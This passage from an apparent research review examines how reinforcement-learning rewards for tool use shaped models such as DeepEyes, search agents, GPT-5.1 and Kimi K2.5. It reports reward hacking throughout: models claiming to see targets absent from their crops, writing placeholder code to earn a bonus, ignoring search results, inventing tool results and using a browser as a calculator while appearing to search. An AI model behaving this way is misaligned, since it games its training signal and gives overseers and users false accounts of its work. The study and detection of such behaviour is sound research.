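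In 73 per cent of DeepEyes' rollouts on V-Star, either the model was nearly certain of the right answer before zooming or none of its crops added as much as 0.01 to the difference. It used the tool effectively in only 8 per cent. It did not zoom in the remaining 19 per cent, but it always zoomed on V-Star in Zhao and colleagues' tests, so the two teams must have run the model somewhat differently.

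### How the false claims grew during training

Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes' training with its released code and questions, and tested the model every ten steps. The share of target-free crops in which it claimed to see the target rose from 51.7 to 100 per cent, while the share of visible targets it missed fell from 24.6 per cent to zero. Before training, the model could tell the two kinds of crop apart to some extent, and would have been right about 62 per cent of the time if they were equally common. By the end, it claimed to see the target in every crop.

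Over the same period, the model's accuracy on V-Star without tools rose from 71.9 to 83.3 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the crops stopped mattering because the model got better at answering from the whole picture and could earn the outcome reward without reading the crop. They therefore blame the training questions, too many of which the model could answer without zooming.

Tool-free accuracy can rise without a bonus or a tool during training. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* compares training with and without a zoom tool, using only an outcome reward. Qwen2.5-VL, which was also the starting model for DeepEyes, ended with a tool-free accuracy of 63.6 per cent after training with the tool and 64.4 per cent after training without it.

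### Did the bonus cause decorative zooms?

Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the training without the bonus, so their audit can't separate the bonus's effect from that of the questions. Wang and colleagues suspect a broader cause, that rewards based on the final answer don't distinguish useful zooms from useless ones. They add that proving this would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

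Other experiments suggest that the bonus at least kept the model zooming. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the model without a bonus stopped using its tool. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Qwen2.5-VL kept using the tool without a bonus, but often not when it should have. The researchers looked at 370 questions from three tests that the model got wrong throughout, with or without the tool. It had not zoomed on 271 of them, and in a sample of 100 of these, the researchers judged that it should have zoomed on 82. On the other 99 questions, it zoomed and still failed. The crop was badly chosen in 52 of those cases, and in another 37 it showed enough to answer the question but the model got it wrong.

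The clearest evidence against the bonus comes from Xiaohongshu's own follow-up, *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which aimed to train a model to write and run code. With no bonus, the model wrote faulty code at first and then stopped writing any. Adding DeepEyes' tool bonus led it to produce working code, but as training continued, it settled on one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. One block was enough to earn the bonus, and a block without real code couldn't cause an error. The final system was trained with a warm-up on worked examples, followed by rewards for accuracy and format only.

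CodeV's results show that a more precise bonus might not have solved the problem. CodeV earned a reward for cropping the right region, but that reward did not depend on what it reported seeing there. It reported not seeing the target in 87.9 per cent of the crops that contained it. CodeV usually zoomed again after a crop missed the target, but this is weak evidence of careful checking because it also rejected most of the good crops.

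### Choosing questions that need a zoom

Zhao and colleagues trained their own model, FaithTwI, without a bonus for zooming. They started from the same model as DeepEyes but chose questions where a zoom should make a difference. They used software to find small objects in large pictures and another model to write 13,000 questions about them. They discarded questions that were ambiguous or that a model could guess without seeing the picture.

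They then retested questions at every training step, because a question that needs a zoom at the start may not need one later. The current model answered each question several times from the whole picture alone and several times with the correct crop supplied. They trained on the question only if the crop raised accuracy by at least a set amount. For example, a question the model got right 30 per cent of the time without the crop and 80 per cent with it would pass, but one it got right 90 per cent of the time either way would not. Only 23 per cent of the tested questions passed.

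The reward also included a small bonus for not zooming, the reverse of DeepEyes' scheme. The model attempted each question twelve times. If at least six attempts were right, including at least three without a zoom, each correct attempt without a zoom earned an extra 0.2 on top of the 0.9 for a right answer. Like other rewards for economical tool use, this bonus could discourage tool use too much. When Zhao and colleagues kept the bonus but stopped selecting questions, the model was using the zoom in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts by step 24.

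Before all this, the model trained on 1,000 worked examples as a warm-up. Some showed the model answering directly, and others showed it zooming and describing what it saw. In some, the first crop missed the target, so the model tried elsewhere. In others, it searched several places and concluded that the picture didn't contain the answer.

FaithTwI correctly classified whether the target was visible in 94.5 per cent of the replaced crops. It scored 77.3 on HR-Bench 8K with zooming and 71.5 without. When a crop missed the target, it nearly always detected the miss and zoomed again. Its own crops missed the target only 22 times in the audit, and it falsely reported the target as visible in four of those cases.

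Zhao and colleagues retrained the model with parts of the method removed, which helps to test their explanation.

| Version | Claimed to see an absent target | Denied seeing a visible target | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.2% | 8.7% | 77.3 |
| No bonus for direct answers | 4.9% | 9.8% | 74.8 |
| No such bonus and no selection of questions | 7.4% | 8.9% | 71.9 |
| No warm-up | 96.3% | 0.0% | 73.3 |

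The version without a warm-up behaved almost exactly like DeepEyes, though it never earned anything for zooming. A model can therefore learn to ignore its crops without a per-action bonus. Easy questions can't be the whole explanation either, because this version also trained on questions selected because the crop helped. With the warm-up, false claims stayed at 7.4 per cent even when Zhao and colleagues stopped selecting questions, although most of the questions they had tested would have failed the selection.

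The warm-up therefore seems to have done the most to make the model's reports accurate, while selecting questions mainly improved its answers on very large images. The content of the examples probably matters more than their number, since CodeV learned from 333,000 of them. The missing warm-up may explain DeepEyes' false claims better than either the bonus or the questions. The bonus remains the best explanation for why DeepEyes kept zooming even though zooming helped it so little.

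Zhao and colleagues also trained the model to respond correctly when it could not see the answer. In 7.5 per cent of the training questions, they hid the part of the picture that contained the answer, and the correct response was that it was not visible. Without these questions in training, the model's score on HaloQuest, a test of visual hallucination, fell from 70.7 to 31.7.

### Rewarding tool use first, then only answers

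A developer can also reward good tool use in the first stage of training and only correct answers in the second. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Amazon, compares this approach with a conditional bonus like the one in DeepEyes and with rewarding accuracy alone. The study starts from the same Qwen model and adds tools for rotating and flipping images and for drawing lines and points on charts.

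In the first stage, the researchers knew the right action for each exercise, such as which region to enlarge or which way to turn a sideways page, and rewarded the model for how close it came. Half of the reward was for the best action in the rollout, and half was for the result the model picked as correct. Neither half accumulated over actions, so repeating a good action earned nothing extra. In the second stage, the model could still use the tools but earned no reward for doing so.

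| Training | Rotated or flipped documents | Small details (VisualProbe) | Average of 11 test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.2 | 28.4 | 55.9 |
| Accuracy only | 62.6 | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Accuracy and conditional bonus | 71.1 | 44.1 | 63.4 |
| Accuracy and tool rewards together | 58.1 | 41.4 | 62.3 |
| Tool rewards first, then accuracy only | 77.3 | 46.5 | 67.8 |

In the Amazon experiment, adding the conditional bonus raised four of the eleven scores and lowered seven, a much less favourable result than Zheng and colleagues reported. Training on accuracy alone did not cause the collapse on HR-Bench 4K that they had seen, which is another reason to doubt their run without a bonus. The Amazon researchers also noticed that with the conditional bonus the model often answered before using its tools, as DeepEyes did.

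The two-stage model still made about three to five tool calls per question in the second stage, even though the calls no longer earned a reward. The model trained on accuracy alone made about one, and the conditional bonus raised that only slightly. Giving the tool rewards and the accuracy reward at the same time produced the lowest average of any trained version, because the model tended to revert to reasoning in words alone. The order of the rewards therefore seems to matter, although the two-stage model's 200 extra training steps may account for some of its advantage.

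The exercises also had to require the tool, as Zhao and colleagues later argued. When the first stage included documents that were already upright, the model learned to say that the original page was correct and ignored its tools' results. Removing those documents raised accuracy on rotated and flipped pages from 67.1 to 79.4 per cent, while the average number of tool calls fell from 7.0 to 4.3.

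## Search agents and GPT-5.1: calls made but not used

Zhao and colleagues could catch DeepEyes making false claims because they knew where the target was in each picture. A web search is harder to check because several pages may contain the answer, and the model may have known it before searching.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why search is also harder to reward than code. When a model runs a program to multiply two large numbers, the output usually goes straight into the answer, and a faulty program produces an error or a wrong value. A web page affects the answer only through the model's reasoning. Suppose a model searches for the year a bridge opened, finds a page that gives 1931, and answers 1931. The model may have read the date or remembered it, and the rollout can look the same either way. Code calls can also be empty, like the blocks of placeholder comments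 in the DeepEyesV2 experiment, but a developer can see that by reading the program.

### Rewarding the search first and the answer later

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, trained two small language models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, to search Wikipedia for answers to questions that needed facts from more than one page. In the first stage, which used 350 questions, a rollout earned 0.5 for making at least one search and 0.5 for following the required format, regardless of its answer. The second stage, which used 8,148 questions, dropped the search bonus and set the reward to the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, minus 2 if the rollout broke the format rules.

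The first-stage bonus had a quota of one search and applied to only about 4 per cent of the training questions, which left little time for a habit of needless searching to form. Without the first stage, the Llama model never searched and answered from memory.

In some runs, the model used an easier trick and wrote its own "retrieved" documents without sending a query. Song and colleagues made this a format violation. They also excluded real search results from the text they trained the model to produce.

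They describe how the number of searches changed but give no counts. Training on harder questions led to more searches and raised average accuracy on three tests from 58.8 to 60.8 per cent. Switching the Llama model's training algorithm to GRPO also led to more searches, but average accuracy barely changed, from 58.9 to 59.0 per cent. The model answered seven more of the 125 questions correctly on one test, but its accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points on another. None of these second-stage searches earned a bonus, so a model can search more under an outcome reward alone, with or without much gain in accuracy.

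A poorly chosen outcome reward caused a different kind of padding. When Song and colleagues gave full credit to any answer that contained the reference answer, the model wrote long answers full of irrelevant material. The overlap score discourages this. If the reference answer is "William IV" and the model writes twenty words that include those two, it scores 2 × 2 / (20 + 2), or about 0.18, instead of 1.

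A model can also search badly even when it reads the results. Song and colleagues asked when the last British king from the House of Hanover died. A model trained to imitate worked examples looked up the date of George III's death without first checking that he was the last Hanoverian king, and answered 1820. It then treated the date as confirmation that he was. The model trained by reinforcement learning first searched for who the last king was, found William IV, and correctly answered 1837.

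Some evidence suggests that the model trained with reinforcement learning used its search results. When Song and colleagues replaced the stored copy of Wikipedia with live Google searches, the model's accuracy on one test rose by 18.2 per cent, which would be unlikely if it ignored them. However, another model summarized the live pages first and may have contributed to the gain.

### Two failures without a bonus per call

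Ma and colleagues studied agents that can choose between several sources of information. Developers usually train such agents with the reward

λ × format + (1 − λ) × answer,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of each part. There is no bonus for each call. But the format part checks that calls are well formed, so a well-formed call helps a rollout earn it whether or not the model reads the result. Ma and colleagues use the term "tool-call hacking" for behaviour that scores well on format and answers while the model's reasoning does not depend on what the tools return.

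One form of it is relying on a single tool. The agent DeepResearcher originally had a web search tool that returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and a browser that opens a page and summarizes the relevant passages. Ma and colleagues retrained it with a third tool that looks up facts in a structured database. The retrained agent made 94.6 per cent of its calls to web search and 3.2 per cent to the browser, or about one page opened for every thirty searches.

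They track this with a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its calls,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log K,

where pᵢ is the share of calls to tool i and K is the number of tools. H is 1 if the agent uses every tool equally and 0 if it uses only one. With three tools, and the remaining 2.2 per cent of calls going to the database, the retrained agent's score would be about 0.22.

Ma and colleagues' explanation is that web search happened to earn some reward early in training, so the algorithm kept reinforcing it, while no part of the reward encouraged the agent to learn what the other tools were for. The retrained agent scored lower than the original on five of seven tests, so it gained little from the extra tool. The lopsided pattern alone would not prove waste, since a short extract is often enough to answer a simple factual question.

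The other form of tool-call hacking is reasoning that stays the same when the evidence changes. When Ma and colleagues replaced everything a tool had returned with the single word "content", DeepResearcher moved on to the next step as if it had found the information. They report that this happened consistently but show only one example and give no rate, so this evidence is weaker than the audits of DeepEyes.

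### Making the model cite its evidence

*Proof-of-Use* proposes a remedy that starts by giving every search result an identifier. After each tool call, the model must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers of the ones it will use. It first learns this routine from worked examples written by GPT-5, a much stronger model.

Reinforcement learning then uses three scores. The citation score for a step is +1 if the statement is well formed, the cited identifiers exist, and the model cites something only when it has called the results helpful. Otherwise the score is −1. The rollout gets the average over all steps after the first, so a rollout with ten correct citations scores no higher than one with two. Averaging still leaves a small incentive to add unnecessary steps, because a rollout with one valid and one invalid step scores 0, and two more valid steps raise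 that to 0.5.

The evidence test checks whether the model's verdict depends on what the tool returned. A program picks one step at random from those with valid citations, much as the managers in Shenzhen checked a random share of the interns' work. If the model called the results helpful, the program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic. The reward equals the resulting fall in the probability of "helpful", so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the model called the results unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant passage written by another model and rewards a rise in that probability. The passage must be relevant but need not be true, so this half of the test could teach a model to accept plausible falsehoods.

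The third score is for the answer, and it changes during training. At first it mostly measures whether the cited evidence supports the answer, as judged by another model. Later it mostly measures whether the answer is correct. The weight on support is

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c))),

where c is a running average of the model's accuracy, τ is the accuracy at which the two parts have equal weight, and κ sets how sharply the weight shifts. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, for example, α is 0.95 when accuracy is 20 per cent and 0.05 when it is 80 per cent. This form of annealing follows the model's progress instead of a fixed schedule.

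The total reward is the average of the three scores, or −1 if the basic format is wrong. Only the answer score shifts towards outcomes. The citation score and the evidence test keep their full weight until the end of training, and a rollout can score on either only by calling a tool. The table shows what the formulas imply late in training, when α is close to zero.

| Rollout | Citation | Evidence test | Answer | Total |
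|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer from memory, no call | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Right answer, valid citations, verdict ignores the evidence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Right answer, valid citations, verdict follows the evidence | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answer, valid citations, verdict follows the evidence | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.57 |

The scheme therefore contains a large per-action bonus of its own, in effect a quota of one call. A wrong answer with well-handled evidence scores higher than a right answer from memory. A developer may want this in a research agent that has to show its sources, but it also encourages the model to search for things it already knows. A model can also get the full citation score by calling every result unhelpful and citing nothing.

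### Results of Proof-of-Use

The table gives the percentage of answers that a judging model accepted. All the agents in it started from seven-billion-parameter Qwen models.

| Test | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher, retrained with more tools | Proof-of-Use, worked examples only | Proof-of-Use, full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.3 | 61.7 | 45.5 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 66.6 | 67.4 | 41.9 | 78.0 |
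| Natural Questions | 61.9 | 58.7 | 56.0 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 85.0 | 82.1 | 60.6 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 | 26.5 | 12.4 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 72.8 | 70.4 | 35.2 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 52.7 | 54.5 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The fully trained agent scored highest on every test and beat the retrained DeepResearcher by an average of 7.2 points. When answers were scored by word overlap with the reference answer, the average lead was only 4.6 points, and the original DeepResearcher did slightly better on TriviaQA and Bamboogle. Proof-of-Use also rewards answers that a judging model accepts, so some of the larger lead may come from learning to write answers that such a model tends to accept.

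The Proof-of-Use agent also spread its calls more evenly and changed the mix from task to task. Ma and colleagues tested both agents on two sets of biomedical questions after adding a tool unrelated to the subject. DeepResearcher's scores fell by 7.1 and 4.5 points, while the Proof-of-Use agent's fell by 1.7 and 0.4. When the tool results contained only the word "content", the Proof-of-Use agent said it had found nothing relevant and would try another tool.

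Ma and colleagues also varied parts of the reward, and report these results as training curves:

- Testing the evidence at two steps per rollout instead of one made training steadier and raised the final score.
- Giving support and correctness equal weight throughout slowed early learning and lowered the final score.
- Removing the support score made training unstable, and it often collapsed in later stages.

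These comparisons suggest that the support score and its gradual replacement both matter, but they don't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the worked examples. Although the examples alone produced a weak agent, no baseline started from the same examples and then trained on the ordinary reward for format and answers. The worked examples may have been essential here, as they were for FaithTwI.

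### Testing whether the answer used the result

The evidence test scores only the model's verdict on its search results, so a model could learn to recognize helpful pages and still answer from memory. The support score doesn't rule this out, because a remembered answer passes if the cited page happens to contain it.

A more direct test would alter the fact itself. In the bridge example, the developer could change 1931 to 1934 on the page and let the model continue. If the answer becomes 1934, the page determined it. If the answer stays at 1931, the model may have ignored the page, seen a conflicting date on another page, or rightly trusted a well-known date. Rewarding the model for changing its answer would therefore teach it to believe whatever it reads. The test is safer for comparing models over many questions, with unaltered reruns to show how often the answer changes by chance.

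Removing the information altogether avoids this difficulty, because a model has no good reason to report a finding from an empty page. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes such a test. OpenAI asked questions that required browsing, made every browser call return an error, and measured how often the model was deceptive. This test detects invented findings, but not cases where a model reads a real page and ignores it.

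### GPT-5.1 and the browser as calculator

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025 and which millions of people used, sometimes treated its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this "calculator hacking" and classify it as a new form of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that they knew of in ChatGPT traffic.

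Their paper does not identify the reward behind the behaviour, so the case can't show that a bonus for browser calls caused it. An outcome reward from a grader that gave higher scores to answers backed by browsing, or something else, could have had the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the category "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests a link to the need to cite sources but doesn't explain how the habit arose.

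The behaviour resembles that of the Wells Fargo clerks who moved money into unwanted accounts to make them look active. Both leave a record of activity that is not what it appears to be. Calculator hacking should be easier to detect than an ignored search result, because the call contains a sum instead of a query. It was also rare, occurring in about 11 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 turns. OpenAI estimated that the same model was deceptive in some way in 1.6 per cent of real traffic, or 1,600 per 100,000. The two figures come from different samples, so the comparison is rough.

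### A forecast that was 21 times too low

Before OpenAI released a new model, Williams and colleagues wanted to predict how often it would misbehave. They took real conversations with the previous model, with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then read the reply and the reasoning behind it, and labelled any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they applied the same labels to real conversations with the new model.

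According to a retrospective test, an automated audit of such simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, though its frequency was harder to predict.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

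The calculator forecast was the worst of the 20. It was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, too low by a factor of about three. The method did much better on the more common problem of misstating or inventing tool results, where it predicted a threefold rise almost exactly.

The forecast could have been wrong because people asked GPT-5.4 different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which ChatGPT runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so any remaining gap between the simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulation. They found that the simulation caused most of the largest errors, including this one. With a perfect simulation, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.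 The two sources of error multiply, so the simulation must have accounted for a factor of at least eight in the calculator forecast.

They suspect the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed it. The difference evidently did not affect all tool-related behaviour equally, since the forecast for misstated results was accurate.

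OpenAI had used an earlier version of these forecasts in the GPT-5.4 system card. Before release, the company concluded that the model was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in misaligned behaviour, especially in the most concerning categories. Calculator hacking then became three times as common as with GPT-5.2, though it still affected only about one turn in 2,800. The card's estimates for eleven kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment and hate, were more accurate, all within a factor of about five of the rates that Williams and colleagues later measured. OpenAI warned in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 card, that its forecasts of misalignment probably contained "meaningful bias".

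Simulating tools is difficult because their results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of a website or files. Williams and colleagues tried to solve this for coding agents inside OpenAI by having another model imitate the tools. At first, a model asked to tell real rollouts from simulated ones picked the simulated one as real only 11.6 per cent of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce. They did not test this on ChatGPT's browser, so it is unclear how much it would improve a forecast of calculator hacking.

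## Kimi K2.5: a bonus for launching sub-agents

The reward behind calculator hacking is unknown, but Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, published the form of the reward it used to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That reward included a bonus for launching sub-agents, copies of a model that each work on part of a task. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), warns that such a bonus can lead a model to launch many sub-agents without dividing the work usefully. It describes three safeguards but gives no figures on how often the problem occurred.

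### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* gives the example of a user who asks for the three leading YouTube channels in each of 100 subjects. A single agent would research the subjects one after another, and what it read would fill its context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. In K2.5's Agent Swarm mode, an orchestrator divides the task, launches up to 100 sub-agents that work in parallel, and combines their results. Each sub-agent keeps its own record of what it has read and passes on only what the orchestrator needs.

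Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The sub-agents came from earlier versions of the model, and their weights were frozen, so training did not change them. The correctness of the final answer is weak evidence of how well each sub-agent worked. With the sub-agents frozen, the algorithm treats their reports like search results and adjusts only how the orchestrator divides and assigns the work. Freezing also prevents the sub-agents from learning to report unfinished work as finished to raise the score.

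### A bonus against working alone

Moonshot found that orchestrators often did all the work themselves, which it calls "serial collapse". To delegate well, an orchestrator has to divide the task sensibly, give clear instructions and combine the results. Until it can do all of this, delegating may well produce worse answers than working alone. An outcome reward would then discourage delegation before the orchestrator got good at it, much as it discouraged tool use in *ToolVision*.

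Moonshot therefore added two bonuses to the reward for the task:

score = λ₁ × launching + λ₂ × finishing + performance

The launching term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. The finishing term is the share of assigned subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The performance term measures the success and quality of the final result, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the two bonuses.

The report describes the launching term only in words, so it is unclear whether the reward grows with every sub-agent or stops growing at some number. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey, describes it as a reward for real speed-up over working in sequence. Moonshot's label, "instantiation reward", suggests something closer to a count of sub-agents. A count would also explain why Moonshot worried about useless sub-agents, which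 would raise the count but would not earn a reward for real time savings.

### Could trivial subtasks earn the finishing bonus?

Moonshot added the finishing term to prevent what it calls "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator launches many sub-agents without meaningfully dividing the task. The help page describes the goal as avoiding "empty headcount". A sub-agent given a vague or impossible assignment probably won't finish, which lowers the share of completed subtasks.

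But a sub-agent can easily finish a trivial assignment, such as reporting today's date. As Moonshot describes it, the finishing term does not require a subtask to contribute to the answer. Similarly, a Sears mechanic could do a good repair that the car did not need.

As an invented example of how much this could matter, suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.2, a right answer is worth 1, and the launching term is 0.1 per sub-agent, for up to ten sub-agents.

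| Rollout | Launching bonus | Finishing bonus | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sub-agents, right answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Four useful subtasks, all finished, right answer | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.28 |
| Four useful and six trivial subtasks, all finished, right answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Four useful subtasks, two finished, wrong answer | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Ten impossible subtasks, none finished, wrong answer | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
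| Ten trivial subtasks, all finished, wrong answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |

The finishing term cuts the advantage of assigning impossible subtasks over an honest failed attempt from 0.12 to 0.02, but it raises the advantage of assigning trivial ones from 0.12 to 0.22. On questions the orchestrator can't yet answer, this reward would therefore favour assigning trivial subtasks over making a serious attempt.

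The finishing term is the share of subtasks completed, so trivial subtasks can also hide failures. If the sub-agents finish two of four useful subtasks, the share is 50 per cent. If they also finish six trivial ones, it rises to 80 per cent. The orchestrator can raise its share by creating easier subtasks, as a manager judged on the proportion of projects completed can by choosing easier projects.

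A stricter version could reward a subtask only if the answer got worse when the developer removed that sub-agent's report and reran the orchestrator.

### Reducing both bonuses to zero

Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that the reward eventually depended only on performance. In the example above, ten trivial subtasks and a wrong answer would then earn nothing. R1-Searcher had instead dropped its search bonus all at once between two stages. Moonshot treated its bonuses as temporary from the start, whereas the shoe manufacturer gave up piece rates after they had become too costly.

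Gradually reducing the bonus works better with K2.5's training algorithm than it would with GRPO, because K2.5's algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The incentive to launch more sub-agents therefore shrinks along with the bonus. Under GRPO, on questions where every rollout gave the right answer, the incentive would stay at full strength until the bonus reached zero.

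Zhang points out that Moonshot has not published the schedule, so other developers don't know when the reduction began or how fast it went. The orchestrator may go back to working alone if the reduction begins too early, and has more time to learn to exploit the bonuses if it begins too late. Zhang found no principled schedule for such bonuses in the surveyed papers and suggests tying the reduction to a measurable sign of progress instead of the number of training steps. Ma and colleagues did something similar in *Proof-of-Use*, where the weight on supporting evidence fell as the model's accuracy rose.

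Even a good schedule may not remove habits that the bonuses have already created. Once both weights are zero, launching a useless sub-agent doesn't affect the reward unless it harms the answer or runs into some limit. An orchestrator that learned to launch ten sub-agents where four would do could therefore keep launching ten.

### Counting only the slowest sub-agent

Moonshot limited the length of rollouts in a way that favours dividing the work well. The usual method counts every step an agent takes. Moonshot instead counted critical steps, a measure of how long the whole task takes when sub-agents work at the same time. It divides a rollout into stages. In each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of sub-agents and waits for them. The total is

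critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent),

added up over all stages.

Suppose the task is to find the year each of twelve bridges opened, and each search takes five steps. Launching a group of sub-agents takes the orchestrator one step, however large the group, and writing the final answer takes another.

| Division of the work | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
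| Orchestrator works alone | 61 | 61 |
| Four sub-agents, three bridges each | 17 | 62 |
| Four sub-agents, one with nine bridges and three with one each | 47 | 62 |
| Four sub-agents with three bridges each, launched one after another | 65 | 65 |
| Twelve sub-agents, one bridge each | 7 | 62 |
| Four sub-agents with three bridges each, and eight useless ones that take two steps each | 17 | 78 |

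In the second row, for example, the orchestrator takes one step to launch the group, each sub-agent takes 15 steps, and the answer takes one more. The slowest sub-agent determines how long the group takes, as the slowest worker does in a work cell at the car-parts maker SP.

If a rollout may take at most 40 critical steps, the orchestrator can't finish the task by working alone, by giving one sub-agent most of the bridges or by launching the sub-agents one after another. The limit makes the performance reward favour dividing the work sensibly, even after the bonuses have gone. Moonshot strengthened this effect by training on tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to use sub-agents. Zhao and colleagues similarly trained FaithTwI on questions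 that required zooming in.

In the last row of the table, the eight useless sub-agents add 16 steps of work but no critical steps, because they finish before the others do. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, explains that extra subtasks help only if they shorten the critical path. But the measure doesn't penalize extra subtasks that leave the path unchanged, so it removes a reason for volume inflation without discouraging it. It penalizes useless sub-agents only if they are slower than the useful ones or the orchestrator launches them in a separate stage.

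A limit also gives no reward for finishing well inside it. With 40 critical steps allowed, a division of work that takes 17 counts the same as one that takes 7. The limit doesn't account for total cost either. According to the help page, an Agent Swarm task uses several times as much of a customer's credit as an ordinary agent task. Some of that extra work may be worth the money, but the number of critical steps doesn't measure how much.

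### Accuracy and time savings

Moonshot's training charts show accuracy rising smoothly while the average number of sub-agents working at once also rises. The bonuses evidently did not cause a decline like that of the film-editing agent, whose step scores rose as its work got worse. But the charts can't show whether the orchestrator used more sub-agents because of the bonuses, the limit on critical steps or the choice of tasks.

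The finished model scored higher with sub-agents than without them on all three tests in the report.

| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items of information) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of very large tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp probably came from avoiding a full context. When the single agent could clear its history and continue, it scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm. Splitting the work also keeps the context from filling up, because each sub-agent reads only its own share of the material. Moonshot designed the tasks in its own test to reward parallel work, which makes the 16.7-point gain there less surprising.

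The swarm was also faster, reaching a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, with the largest saving at the highest target. As the target rose from 30 to 70 per cent, the single agent's time rose steeply while the swarm's stayed fairly low. The launch post reports that the swarm cut running time by 80 per cent in the company's internal evaluations, which would make it five times as fast.

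These results come from comparing the same trained model with and without sub-agents, so they show that K2.5 can use sub-agents productively, but not which part of the training was responsible. To find out, Moonshot would have to compare training runs that each left out one element, such as the finishing term, the reduction of the bonuses or the limit on critical steps. The report's main text contains no such comparison. Zhang writes that the public material gives too little detail about such experiments, the data and the training algorithm for others to reproduce the method.

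### More parallel work than time saved

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds. All ten chose their sub-agents from the same pool of smaller models. K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate (the average number of sub-agents running at once), but its time gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a slightly lower rate. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest time gain with only a moderate rate.

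The time gain is the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Suppose an orchestrator launches ten sub-agents together, nine finish in 5 seconds and the tenth takes 100. They would have taken 145 seconds in sequence and took 100 together, so the gain is only 1.45. Dividing the work evenly would have brought the gain much closer to ten. Gao and colleagues conclude that what matters is dividing the work effectively, without needless waiting or repetition, and not how many sub-agents run at once.

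However, the time gain is a flawed test for useless sub-agents. If the sequential time includes everything the sub-agents did, useless work can raise the gain. An orchestrator that launched one necessary sub-agent and nine pointless ones in parallel, each taking 100 seconds, would have a gain of almost ten without saving any time on the necessary work. K2.5's results suggest that it divided work less efficiently than some other models, but they don't show how many of its sub-agents were unnecessary.

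K2.5's accuracy was also low, with an average score of 32.8, ninth out of the ten, while GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5. K2.5 came second at finding the causes of system failures and at a treasure-hunt game. But it scored only 12.1 on a version of WideSearch and 36.5 on downloading files, compared with GPT-5.4's 38.7 and 87.8. Both tasks resemble the kinds on which Moonshot had trained it to launch sub-agents.

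The conditions differed from Moonshot's in ways that probably hurt K2.5. Its sub-agents were other companies' models instead of copies of itself, and the orchestrator had to choose among them using short descriptions. Gao and colleagues also did not let orchestrators use tools or answer by themselves, and hid part of the task from them. As a result, no model in the test could fall into serial collapse, the problem Moonshot's launching bonus was meant to solve.

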